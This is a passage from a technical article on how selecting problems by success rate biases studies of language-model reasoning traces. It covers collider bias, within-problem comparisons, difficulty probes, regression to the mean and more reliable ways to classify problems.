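To see how much of the gap this might explain, Pan and Pan grouped the tasks by the number of operations that an experimenter could edit. This splits the covariance between compliance and correctness exactly into a part from differences between the groups' averages and a part from differences among tasks in the same group. For GLM-5.3, differences between groups account for 3.1 of the 7.4 points, or 42.8% (95% interval 26.8% to 69.1%). The other 4.2 points come from differences among tasks with the same number of editable operations. For DeepSeek-v4-flash, the between-group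 share is 21.9%, but its interval is wide and includes zero.

The number of operations is a rough guide to difficulty. GLM-5.3 solved 75% of the tasks with one operation, 56% of those with three and 30% of those with eleven. Its compliance on the same groups fell from 92% to 38%, then rose to 55%. When Pan and Pan grouped the same GLM-5.3 results by how far the edit moved the right answer, the between-group share dropped to 26.6%. The 42.8% share therefore applies only to grouping by operation count and doesn't estimate how much of the gap difficulty causes. A better measure of difficulty might account for more.

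### Conditioning on a common effect

Selection can also make two unrelated things look related if both affect whether a case is kept. Statisticians call this collider bias. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a school that selects children for academic and sporting ability. Suppose that 10% of children excel academically and 10% excel at sport, that the two are unrelated, and that the school admits every child who excels at either. Then all the pupils who don't excel at sport excel academically, but only 10% of those who excel at sport do. Someone who studied only the pupils could wrongly conclude that sport is bad for schoolwork.

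Griffith and colleagues explain that this is worse than an ordinary unrepresentative sample. A real effect measured in an unrepresentative sample may not apply to other people, but it does exist among the people sampled. The apparent effect of sport on schoolwork doesn't exist even among the pupils, because it comes entirely from how the school chose them.

In Pan and Pan's theory, the correct-answers filter corresponds to the school. A model can reach the right answer by relying on its written reasoning or by using a shortcut, such as copying a value from the prompt. In the simplest version of the theory, either route always gives the right answer, and a model with neither is always wrong. Suppose a model relies on its reasoning half the time and has a shortcut half the time, independently. It is then right 75% of the time and relies on its reasoning in two-thirds of those cases, so the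 filter raises measured reliance from 50% to 67%. Among the correct answers, the model relies on its reasoning in every case without a shortcut, but in only half of the cases with one. The filter has created a correlation between reasoning and shortcuts that doesn't exist in the full data.

Shortcuts, however, reduce the gap in the average, because they keep some cases in the sample that don't rely on reasoning. Without shortcuts, the model would be right only when it relied on its reasoning, so measured reliance would be 100% and the gap would be 50 points. Collider bias is therefore mainly a danger for studies that compare or correlate things within the filtered sample.

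A mixed-outcome filter can also make two independent properties correlated. Suppose half of all problems need a difficult idea and, independently, half need a long calculation. A model always solves problems with neither obstacle, solves those with one obstacle half the time, and never solves those with both. The filter then keeps only the problems with exactly one obstacle, so the ones with short calculations are always the ones that need a difficult idea. A researcher who found that plans matter more on problems with short calculations couldn't tell whether the cause was the short calculation or the difficult idea.

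Shortcuts may have contributed to the gaps in Pan and Pan's main experiments, but the experiments did not establish this. Pan and Pan planted a possible answer in the tasks, and their detector found no case in which a model used it when the prompt was neutrally worded. However, the detector can't detect silent copying when the planted answer is correct, and 72% of the planted answers were correct.

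In separate small tests, models were told to rely on a "definitive" value that was in fact wrong. DeepSeek-v4-pro relied on it in all 12 usable cases and got all 12 wrong. Keeping only correct answers would have removed all 12 cases, and with them the clearest evidence that the model was following the cue. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-v4-flash never followed it.

The simple shortcut theory also fits the main results badly. Given each model's accuracy and compliance, it predicts gaps of 11.7 to 56.3 points, which are 6.4 to 11.7 times the observed gaps. For DeepSeek-v4-flash, the theory fits only if shortcuts are available −9% of the time, which is impossible.

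In Pan and Pan's theory, a filter can reverse the ranking of two models. In one simulated case, a model that relies on its reasoning 45% of the time scores 50.4% after filtering, while one that does so 70% of the time scores 30.8%. This requires extreme conditions, in which reasoning without a shortcut almost never gives the right answer. When Pan and Pan raised that reasoning's success rate from 0.1% to 10%, reversals fell from 40.6% of simulated pairs to fewer than one in 10,000.

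### Recovering the average over all cases

The simplest remedy is to measure every case, which Pan and Pan recommend whenever possible. They could do this because a program supplied the right answer to every altered task, but most questions in ordinary language have no such program. Even with such a program, compliance is hard to interpret on tasks the model originally got wrong, because the answer may have changed appropriately for the wrong reasons. For resampling experiments, the main obstacle to measuring every case is the computation required.

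It takes less work to sample some problems from every success-rate band and weight each band's average by its share of the benchmark. In the invented benchmark, an unweighted average of ten random traces from each band would be about 50% instead of the correct 40.5%, because the bands differ in size. Weighting the bands by 60%, 25% and 15% gives 40.5% on average. With only thirty traces, the typical error is about 8 points, but the estimate is still much closer than 90%.

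Researchers who evaluate models already use such weights. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) sorts questions by estimated difficulty, divides them into groups of roughly equal size, and takes the question nearest the middle of each group. Each chosen question counts in proportion to its group's share of the benchmark. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrites prompts in different styles. Rewriting fails more often at some difficulty levels than others, which can leave too many easy questions, so the paper restores each level to its original weight. Both methods rely on the kept questions being typical of their level. Random sampling within each level makes this true on average.

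Researchers can also use prediction-powered inference. They take a quick measure on every case and a slow one on a random sample, then use the sample to estimate the quick measure's average error and correct for it. For reasoning traces, the quick measure could be forced early answers and the slow one full resampling. But the correction needs a sample drawn with known probabilities from all the cases. As Kawano and colleagues point out, errors measured on a selected sample may not match the errors elsewhere.

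Inverse-probability weighting tries to correct for selection by giving each kept case a weight of 1/π, where π is the probability that the case was kept. A case with π = 0.25 counts four times when it is kept and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once, as it would without selection. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) describes this using the covariance formula. A weighted average is off by the covariance between A and the weighted selection indicator, and this covariance is zero on average if π times the weight is the same for every case.

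If a study samples one answer per problem and keeps only the correct ones, π is the success rate p. Weighting by 1/p restores the original mix of problems, but the sample still contains no wrong answers, so the weighted average recovers the full average only if right and wrong traces on the same problem have the same average value of A.

Pan and Pan tried this on the GLM-5.3 data, where the true average compliance was known to be 50.7%. They estimated each task's chance of being solved from its number of operations and weighted the solved tasks accordingly. This lowered the compliance estimate from 58.1% to 56.4%, removing 23% of the gap. Using the observed success rate for each number of operations instead of a fitted curve lowered the estimate to 55.5%, removing 34%. Most of the gap remained either way because weights based on operation count can't correct for differences among tasks with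 the same count. Without results for the unsolved tasks, a researcher couldn't have known that the corrected estimate was still about 5 points too high.

### Why weights can't restore an excluded band

Weights also become unreliable when some cases have very little chance of being kept. A correct answer to a problem with p = 0.01 would have a weight of 100, so a single lucky answer could dominate the average. The theory therefore usually assumes that every case has some minimum chance of selection. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) calls this an idealisation, since most surveys include a few people who would effectively never respond. In a study that keeps only correct answers, the equivalent cases are problems the model never solves.

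Under a strict mixed-outcome filter, any problem outside the band has selection probability π = 0, so its weight 1/π is undefined. No other weight would help, because a problem that never enters the sample contributes nothing to the weighted average.

This limit comes from the data, not just from one method. Suppose a second invented benchmark has the same mixed-outcome problems as the first, but influential steps appear in 95% of traces on easy problems and 90% on never-solved ones. The full average is 40.5% on the first benchmark and 93% on the second. A researcher who keeps only mixed-outcome problems gets the same data from both. Any calculation based on those data alone, with any weights, must therefore give the same answer for both benchmarks, so it gets the full average wrong for at least one of them.

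If the researcher knows only that mixed-outcome problems make up 25% of the benchmark and that 90% of their traces contain an influential step, the full average could be anywhere from 22.5%, if no discarded trace has such a step, to 97.5%, if all of them do. A statistical model could produce a single figure by extending a trend within the mixed-outcome problems to the rest of the benchmark. However, *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2018) argues that this kind of extrapolation, when applied to people with no chance of entering a survey, rests on belief and not on evidence. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018) likewise concludes that correcting the bias requires additional information about the people the sample doesn't cover. For a study of reasoning traces, the most direct way to get that information is to run the same experiment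 on a random sample of the easy and never-solved problems.

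## Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem

Keeping only mixed-outcome problems, which the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, can distort an average, but it can also remove a different bias. Many studies compare a model's wrong answers with its right ones. Across a whole benchmark, most wrong answers come from hard problems and most right ones from easy problems, so anything typical of hard problems will look like a sign of failure. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same mixed-outcome problem avoids this bias.

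### Do longer traces fail more often?

Suppose that a model attempts two problems 100 times each, and that its right and wrong traces for each problem are equally long.

| Problem | Tokens per trace | Right attempts | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2,000 | 90 | 10 |
| Hard | 8,000 | 20 | 80 |

When attempts at both problems are pooled, the right traces average about 3,100 tokens and the wrong ones about 7,300, or 2.4 times as long. Within each problem, however, length is unrelated to success.

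Real pooled data show gaps of this size. In *U-Space* (2026), which combines three models, the median wrong trace is 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tests how well length alone predicts correctness on MATH-500 and reports an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen right attempt above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. Length would reach 0.85 in the invented example, so a high AUROC doesn't show that length matters within any problem.

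Controlling for the problem can greatly shrink the difference in length between right and wrong traces. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed traces from open reasoning models on H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles. In the pooled data, wrong traces were about 2.2 times as long as right ones, based on average log length. Among attempts at the same puzzle, they were only about 1.3 times as long. Each model had only one scored attempt per puzzle, so the same-puzzle figure compares different models, not repeated attempts by one model.

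Wang's results on Cortes, a test of relational reasoning, were less stable. In the pooled data, every model's wrong traces were longer than its right ones. Right traces were longer once Wang controlled for the item, but wrong traces were again longer in a joint analysis with human data. Each model made only five to eight errors on this test, so none of these estimates is very reliable.

*ShorterBetter* (2025) describes an experiment in which two small DeepSeek reasoning models attempted 150 problems ten times each. The researchers kept only the problems that had both right and wrong answers. On these, wrong answers were longer than right answers to the same problem by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other.

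Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, ran ten models 16 times on each of 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 difficult science questions. They subtracted each question's average from the length and correctness of its traces, then correlated the two differences. For most models, shorter traces were more often correct, and in mathematics the correlation was most consistent on the harder questions. But nine of the ten models were each run at four temperatures, so temperature could explain part of the correlation if it affects both length and accuracy.

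Longer traces therefore seem to fail more often even within a problem, at least for these models. But a model that is stuck may keep writing, so the length may not be the cause of the failure. Feng and colleagues took wrong traces, cut them off after the first abandoned line of reasoning, and let the models continue. DeepSeek R1 then succeeded 20.9% of the time, or 29.4% if the abandoned part was also deleted. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 28.1% and 36.4%, so some of the harm may come from what the extra text contains.

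### How the problem's difficulty cancels out

Conditional logistic regression, a method that epidemiologists use for matched patients, shows what a within-problem comparison relies on. Let x be some feature of an attempt, such as its length in thousands of tokens, and suppose that

P(right) = e^(a + bx) / (1 + e^(a + bx))

Here each problem has its own value of a, which reflects how easy the problem is for the model. The number b is the feature's effect on the log-odds of success, and the method assumes b is the same for every problem.

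Take two independent attempts at one problem, with features x₁ and x₂. The chance that attempt 1 is right and attempt 2 is wrong is e^(a + bx₁)/D, where D = (1 + e^(a + bx₁))(1 + e^(a + bx₂)). The chance of the reverse is e^(a + bx₂)/D. Given that exactly one attempt was right, the chance that it was attempt 1 is therefore

e^(a + bx₁) / (e^(a + bx₁) + e^(a + bx₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(x₁ − x₂)))

D cancels, and so does e^a, because it multiplies every term. The result depends only on b and the difference between the two attempts. If b is −0.2 per 1,000 tokens and attempt 1 is 5,000 tokens shorter, the chance that attempt 1 was the right one is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, whether the problem is easy or hard.

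The method then finds the value of b that makes the observed results most probable. If both attempts at a problem were right, the conditional probability is 1 whatever b is, because there is only one way to get two right answers out of two. The same is true if both were wrong, so neither kind of problem affects the estimate.

If k of the n attempts at a problem are right, the method compares those k attempts with every other possible set of k attempts at that problem. When k is 0 or n, there is no other set, so the problem doesn't affect the estimate. Among the remaining problems, those with an even split between right and wrong answers count most. If b is close to zero and trace lengths vary by the same amount within each problem, a problem's weight is proportional to k(n − k). With 16 attempts, k(n − k) is 64 for a problem with eight right answers and 15 for one with fifteen.

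Fitting an ordinary logistic regression with a separate a for each problem doubles the estimate of b when there are two attempts per problem. Adding more problems doesn't help, because each one adds another unknown a.

The estimate describes only mixed-outcome problems, unless b is the same for all problems. Within-problem relationships seem to vary with difficulty. Feng and colleagues found the length correlation mainly on harder mathematics questions. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) finds that the correlation between the probability a model assigns to an answer and whether the answer is correct is usually small within a question, and tends to be stronger on questions the model solves more often. Neither result gives much reason to assume that an estimate from mixed-outcome problems holds for other problems.

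### Probes that may be reading difficulty

The same confusion can affect a probe that appears to detect whether an answer will be right. Models' activations contain a lot of information about how hard a problem is, and a probe could predict success from that alone.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained difficulty probes on 60 models. They read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, and used rank correlation to measure how closely the probe's ranking of problems matched the recorded difficulty ranking, with 1 being a perfect match.

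| Problems | Source of the difficulty ratings | Best rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AMC (competition mathematics) | Human results | 0.88 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | Human results | 0.81 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | Language models' results | 0.58 |

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent how difficult problems are for humans better than how difficult they are for other models. The comparison is confounded because the ratings come from different sets of problems, and school arithmetic may have less variation in difficulty to detect.

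On AMC, the probe reached 0.84 even on a model with half a billion parameters, so a probe can read difficulty from a weak model. Much of the signal may come from the wording of the problem. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), surface features of the text explain about half the variation in a difficulty probe's output.

Suppose we apply a probe that detects only difficulty to the two invented problems. There are 9,900 ways to pair a right attempt with a wrong one. In 7,400 pairs, the attempts come from different problems, and the probe ranks 97% of these pairs correctly. In the other 2,500, both attempts come from the same problem, so the probe gives them the same score and its AUROC on these pairs is 0.5. The pooled AUROC is 0.85, which can mislead because the probe has no information about any individual attempt.

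*It's the Problem, Not the Path* states this as a general formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × (within-problem AUROC) + (1 − λ) × (between-problem AUROC)

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same problem. If a study takes one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and no pooled score, however high, can show that the probe detects anything about the attempt itself.

The paper also measures how well difficulty alone predicts correctness. Its data include 192,315 answers by DeepSeek R1 to 91,573 problems. Predicting each answer's correctness from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem gives an AUROC of 0.873, without using the question or the trace. Published probes of models' internal states score between 0.79 and 0.95.

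Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem can show whether a probe is detecting something about the attempt or only about the problem. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* reconstructs a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of a trace, using 128 MATH problems with 256 attempts each. The pooled AUROC is 0.849, close to the published 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare, the same probe scores 0.496 within problems (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), which is no better than guessing. This suggests that nearly all the information the probe used was about the problem.

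Other signals have passed a test of this kind. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs its layers four times for each token. On a set of logic questions, a probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning from attempts that had not yet stated an answer. When Kirin compared a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, the probe ranked the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for a baseline that used simple facts about the question and the model's confidence in its tokens. Across questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.683 and the baseline's was 0.681, so that comparison alone would have made it look like a difficulty probe.

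Kirin then examined what the probe was detecting. In most pairs, the wrong attempt stated its answer sooner. The probe did well on those pairs (76%) and barely beat chance on the others (52%), so it may mostly detect attempts that will state an answer early. A simple classifier that used the words of the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe. On school arithmetic, the probe ranked the right attempt higher in only 53% of pairs, and the interval included chance.

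Some studies compare attempts at problems of similar difficulty instead of attempts at the same problem. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) groups questions by how many of three other models solved them. Within these groups, the confidence scores it tests still reach average AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.79. This is evidence that the scores reflect more than difficulty, but it is weaker than a within-problem test because there are only four groups, and two questions in the same group can differ a lot in how hard they are for the model being tested.

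### The same trade in economics

Economists have used within-group comparisons for decades, often grouping by family instead of by problem. Children who attend Head Start, a US preschool programme for poor children, tend to come from poorer families than those who don't, so differences between the two groups could reflect family background rather than the programme. A fixed-effects model gives each family its own baseline and in effect compares siblings.

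Miller, Shenhav and Grosz (2023) point out in *Selection into Identification in Fixed Effects Models, with Application to Head Start* that a family fixed effects estimate of Head Start's effect depends only on families in which some children attended and others didn't, which they call switchers. Only 213 of the 2,986 white children in their data belonged to switcher families.

If each of n children attends independently with probability p, the chance that a family is a switcher is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is also the chance that n attempts at a problem with success rate p include both right and wrong answers. It is highest at p = 0.5 and rises with n, so larger families are more likely to be switchers.

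Switcher families differed from the others in many ways. In the full sample, which included Black families, the averages were as follows.

| | Switcher families | Other families |
|---|---|---|
| Family income when the child was 3 to 6 | $31,809 | $52,574 |
| Mother's years of education | 9.3 | 11.2 |
| Household size when the child was 4 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Children with a single mother at age 4 | 25% | 10% |

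These differences matter because Head Start appeared to help children from larger families more. For white children, the sibling comparison suggested that attending raised the chance of going to college by 12 percentage points. When Miller and colleagues reweighted the switcher families to resemble white Head Start participants in general, the estimate fell to 2.1 points with a standard error of 5.9, so the effect could well be zero.

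The reweighted figure relies on the assumption that switcher families benefit as much as other families with the same measured characteristics. The equivalent assumption for a language model would be that a problem it always solves behaves like a mixed-outcome problem of the same topic and length. This is harder to accept because the two problems are known to differ in success rate.

The parallel is closest for Wang's analysis, where correctness is the explanatory variable and has to vary within an item, as attendance has to vary within a family. With language models, unlike with families, researchers can sample more attempts at the same problem. A problem with a success rate of p = 0.95 has a 9.5% chance of producing both right and wrong answers in two attempts, and a 56% chance in sixteen. More sampling can therefore widen the range of problems compared, but it can't add problems that the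 model always solves or never solves.

Miller and colleagues also warn that a within-family estimate can differ from a pooled one partly because it describes different families, and not only because it removes bias. Similarly, if the link between length and failure weakens when researchers compare attempts at the same problem, they may have removed the effect of difficulty or dropped the problems where the link was strongest. They could at least report how many problems had both right and wrong answers and how those problems differ from the rest. Economists seldom do this either. Of 35 papers that Miller and colleagues reviewed, about a third gave the number of switchers and only one compared them with other families.

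The better comparison depends on the claim. If a probe is meant to flag likely failures across everything a model is asked, problem difficulty is useful information and the pooled score is a fair measure. A claim that the probe detects an attempt going wrong requires comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem, and the result then covers only problems the model answered both correctly and incorrectly.

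Selecting problems from a narrow range of success rates can remove those where early signs of failure are strongest. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* tests each problem separately for these signs and finds them concentrated in three of the 22 problems, which the model solved about 89% of the time on average. In two of the three, failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones because the model answered without reasoning. Keeping only problems with success rates of 25–75% would have removed at least two of these three problems.

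## Errors in the success rates used for selection

Researchers filter problems by an estimated success rate. With ten attempts per problem, as in Bogdan and colleagues' screen, some easy problems fall within the 25–75% band by chance, and some mixed-outcome problems fall outside it.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of exactly k successes in n attempts is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. With n = 10, adding this up for k = 3 to 7 gives the chance that a problem passes a selection rule requiring three to seven successes in ten attempts.

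| True success rate p | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 0.6 | 82% |
| 0.7 | 62% |
| 0.8 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 7.0% |
| 0.95 | 1.2% |

A 7% error rate matters a lot when easy problems are common. If a pool holds 800 problems with p = 0.9 and 50 with p = 0.5, about 56 of the easy problems and 45 of the mixed-outcome ones pass, so more than half of the selected problems are ones the filter was meant to exclude. Suppose influential steps appear in 90% of traces on mixed-outcome problems and 20% on easy ones, as in the first invented benchmark above. The researcher would find them in about 51% of traces and might report this as the figure for mixed-outcome problems.

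### Regression to the mean

Most of the easy problems that pass have exactly seven successes. In this pool, about 46 easy problems and 6 mixed-outcome ones get that score, so new attempts at them would succeed about 85% of the time rather than 70%. This is regression to the mean. When researchers select cases by a noisy score, a second measurement tends to be closer to the average of the original pool, which is 88% here.

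Across the 101 selected problems, the model succeeded in 60% of the screening attempts and would succeed in 72% of new ones. If a researcher used the screening attempts as a baseline and then ablated a component that does nothing, measured accuracy would rise by 12 points.

Selecting successes has the opposite effect. Suppose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a researcher keeps each problem that the model solves in a single attempt. If the model solves a given problem with probability p, it solves it twice in a row with probability p². These probabilities average 1/2 and 1/3 across all the problems, so a fresh attempt at a kept problem succeeds with probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 and fails a third of the time, even without any intervention.

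An intervention study therefore needs a control: a fresh run on the same selected problems without the intervention. Regression to the mean affects both runs equally, so subtracting the control's failure rate from the intervention's cancels it out. If 45% of answers become wrong after an intervention and 33% become wrong in the control, the intervention raised the failure rate by 12 percentage points.

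Greedy decoding greatly reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1 8B twice on the same 25,000 or so benchmark questions with the same command. Overall accuracy changed by only 0.02 points, but 1.3% of the answers switched from right to wrong or the reverse. Changing the hardware or the serving software raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. The cause is rounding. The sum of many rounded numbers depends slightly on the order in which they are added, and a tiny difference can change which token has the highest probability.

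Some interpretability studies already include such controls. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) investigates how models correct themselves after an experimenter alters their activations. It repeats the procedure about 2,500 times per model without the alteration and reports no self-corrections. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) includes an unmodified run in every batch of interventions. For its larger models, it also measures how much results shift when only the batch size and caching change, and it ignores interactions between neurons smaller than three times that shift.

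One control run per problem is enough to correct an average over many problems, but it gives little information about any single problem. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compares successive versions of open models question by question. Using one greedy answer per version missed 42% of the questions whose success rate had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of the questions whose success rate had not.

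### What zero successes means

A model that fails all ten attempts at a problem may still have a success rate well above zero. The usual upper bound is the rate u at which n failures in a row would happen 5% of the time, so (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05. For ten attempts, u is about 26%, which is inside the 25–75% band.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on p (one-sided, 95%) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
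| 50 | 5.8% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |

The last row is an example from *The Invisible Leash* (2025), which notes that the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The same calculation applies to perfect scores, so ten successes in ten are compatible with a success rate as low as 74%. For scores in between, researchers can use the exact limits that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, as *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) does for pass/fail tests. For seven successes in ten, these limits give a two-sided 95% interval from 35% to 93%.

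*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) calls a problem hard if the model fails all eight attempts. It examines how training on easy, medium and hard problems changes features inside the model. The paper acknowledges that eight failures show only that the model's chance of success is low, but by the bound above that chance could be as high as 31%.

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that "never solved" labels are often wrong. It re-examines a claim that models can't learn from certain problems in training. The original selection rule left out problems that had never earned a reward during a training run. When Chakma and colleagues applied the rule to five runs of their own, it removed 218 problems. In a separate test with 128 attempts at each problem, the model solved 116 of the 218 at least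 once.

Kübler and colleagues ran into the same limit when they tried to shrink a benchmark. They ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and found 5,604 questions that it got right every time or wrong every time. They proposed dropping these when testing whether compression damages a model, since a question on which both versions agree adds nothing to the comparison. Yet when they compressed the model's weights to four bits, 356 of the 2,472 answers that changed (14%) were to questions they had proposed dropping. The share is approximate because the reported numbers of dropped and kept questions add up to slightly more than the benchmark contains.

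### Selecting and measuring with the same samples

The 12-point rise in the example above comes from using the same attempts both to choose the problems and to describe them. Neuroscientists call this mistake "double dipping", a term Kriegeskorte and colleagues used in the title of a 2009 paper.

Selection can also make noise look like an effect within a single trace. Suppose a model's success rate is 50%, none of the trace's 144 sentences affects it, and a researcher estimates each sentence's effect by comparing two sets of 100 rollouts. Each estimated difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the largest of the 144 differences will typically be around 19 points. A researcher who picked out that sentence and reported its effect from the same rollouts would be reporting noise, since the effect would average zero in new rollouts. Ko and colleagues avoided this by rerunning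 their models on either side of each cliff token.

Leaderboards have a similar bias. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) notes that among equally good models, the scores near the top tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tests systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrite that scores best on a small set of questions. The gain was smaller on held-out questions than on those used for selection, by about as much as sampling noise would predict.

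*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction for adaptive benchmarking, in which developers try many prompts on a benchmark and report the best score. The method, SIREN, takes a fixed shortlist of prompts and a set of questions that weren't used in the prompt search. It randomly splits the questions in half, uses one half to set each prompt's weight and the other to score the prompts, then averages the results over ten splits. Its confidence intervals account for uncertainty in both the weights and the scores.

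Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with eleven models. The winning prompt's own score exceeded their reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's average error against this reference was at most 0.2 points. This comparison favours SIREN because the reference uses SIREN's weights. These give a prompt that scores five points higher only about 5% more weight, so the reference is close to a plain average of the shortlist, and a truly better prompt should score above that average.

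One of their baselines gives a better idea of how much the reuse itself added. For this baseline, they picked the best prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, again over ten splits. The winning prompt's own score was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this baseline in all four comparisons, so the reuse probably added less than a point.

Researchers can select problems in the same way, using half of the attempts at each problem to decide whether to select it and the other half to measure it.

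Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, kept selection and measurement fully separate. They studied how individual answers change when a company replaces one version of a model with the next, using GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. To find benchmarks with room for change, they drew 30 questions at random from each of eleven candidates and ran every model ten times on each question. In each of three categories, they chose the benchmark with the highest share of questions on which at least one model's accuracy was between 0.1 and 0.9, provided that share was at least 35%. The chosen benchmarks had shares of 43%, 57% and 70%, compared with 7% for MMLU-Pro.

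Xu and Wu used the band to choose whole benchmarks, not single questions, so their final set of 900 questions still included ones that the models always or never got right. They left the screening data out of the main analysis and collected 50 new answers per question from each model. Chance results in the screening could therefore have led them to choose a less informative benchmark, but couldn't have distorted the changes they measured on it. Such chance results are likely with a band this wide, because one wrong answer in thirty attempts is enough for a question to count as informative.

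The 50 answers per question also show how unreliable single answers are. Xu and Wu made 2,700 comparisons, one for each pair of versions on each question, and drew one answer at random from each version. In 1,868 comparisons the two success rates were practically equivalent, yet in 51 of these the single answers changed between right and wrong. Of the 457 comparisons with a reliable change, 232 showed no change in the single answers. Xu and Wu say their rates of change describe informative benchmarks, not everything people use the models for.

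### How to classify problems more reliably

Chakma and colleagues measured how many attempts it takes to label a problem's difficulty reliably. They called a problem hard if Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, solved it in at most 10% of attempts. They labelled 1,023 MATH problems twice, using new attempts by the same model, and divided the number of problems labelled hard both times by the number labelled hard at least once. With 32 attempts per problem, this agreement was 0.80. Agreement between separately trained copies of the model was 0.75, so sampling noise alone could produce about four-fifths of the disagreement that seemed to come from training.

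The agreement predicted from the spread of success rates is 0.63 with 8 attempts, 0.73 with 16 and 0.88 with 128. The projected number of attempts needed is 242 for an agreement of 0.90 and 2,111 for 0.95. To test the method, predictions for 40 and 64 attempts were fixed before the data were collected, and both measured values were within the predicted ranges. These figures apply to one model, one set of problems and one cut-off. A pool with few problems near the cut-off would need far fewer attempts.

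Unreliable labels also make later measurements less precise. Chakma and colleagues compared how similar the training gradients were among easy problems and among hard ones, and found a ratio of about 2.3. Uncertainty about which problems were hard by itself gave this ratio a 95% interval 0.41 wide when the labels were based on eight attempts, and 0.14 wide when they were based on 128.

The simplest remedy is to retest the selected problems with fresh samples. For the 101 problems selected from the pool of 850, 50 new attempts each would take about 5,000 rollouts. A problem with p = 0.9 has about a one in a thousand chance of a success rate between 25% and 75% in 50 attempts, so the retest would remove nearly all the easy problems and keep nearly all the mixed-outcome ones.

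Combining attempts into one estimate is better than making a problem pass several small tests. Chakma and colleagues tried both methods with 128 attempts per problem. A single estimate gave an agreement of 0.88, compared with 0.79 when a problem had to count as hard in each of four blocks of 32. Requiring a problem to count as hard in every block favours problems far below the cut-off, so it changes which problems are labelled hard.

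Researchers can also make fewer attempts at clear cases and more at problems near the cut-offs. In another test, Chakma and colleagues attempted each problem at least 8 times and stopped once the results showed clearly which side of the cut-off it was on, or after 64 attempts. This averaged 20.3 attempts per problem instead of a fixed 32, and the share of labels that disagreed with a more thorough measurement fell from 6.7% to 4.9%.

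A third remedy is to model the spread of success rates across the whole pool. If the researcher in the invented example knew that the pool held 800 easy problems and 50 mixed-outcome ones, they could use each problem's success count to calculate how likely it is to be mixed-outcome. The chance is 91% for a problem with five successes in ten attempts, but only 11% for one with seven. Keeping only problems with three to five successes would leave about 28 mixed-outcome problems and one easy one, without any further attempts. However, it would discard 17 of the 45 mixed-outcome problems that the original rule would have kept.

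In practice, researchers have to estimate the spread from the same counts. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) does this for 57 problems with a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. It chooses the values that make the observed counts most probable. The best estimate for a problem with k successes in n attempts is then (a + k)/(a + b + n), which pulls each score towards the pool's average, a/(a + b). In a pool with a = 9 and b = 1, whose average is 90%, seven successes in ten give an estimate of 80%. In an evenly spread pool (a = b = 1), the same score gives 67%.

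The curve should be fitted to the raw counts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) warns that converting the counts to success rates before fitting the curve can give overconfident estimates when there are few attempts, because it treats sampling noise as real differences between problems. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a beta curve fitted to a rounded version of evenly spread success rates puts too much weight on rates near zero. Chakma and colleagues estimated the whole distribution from their counts without assuming a particular shape.

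### Temperature, token limits and prompts

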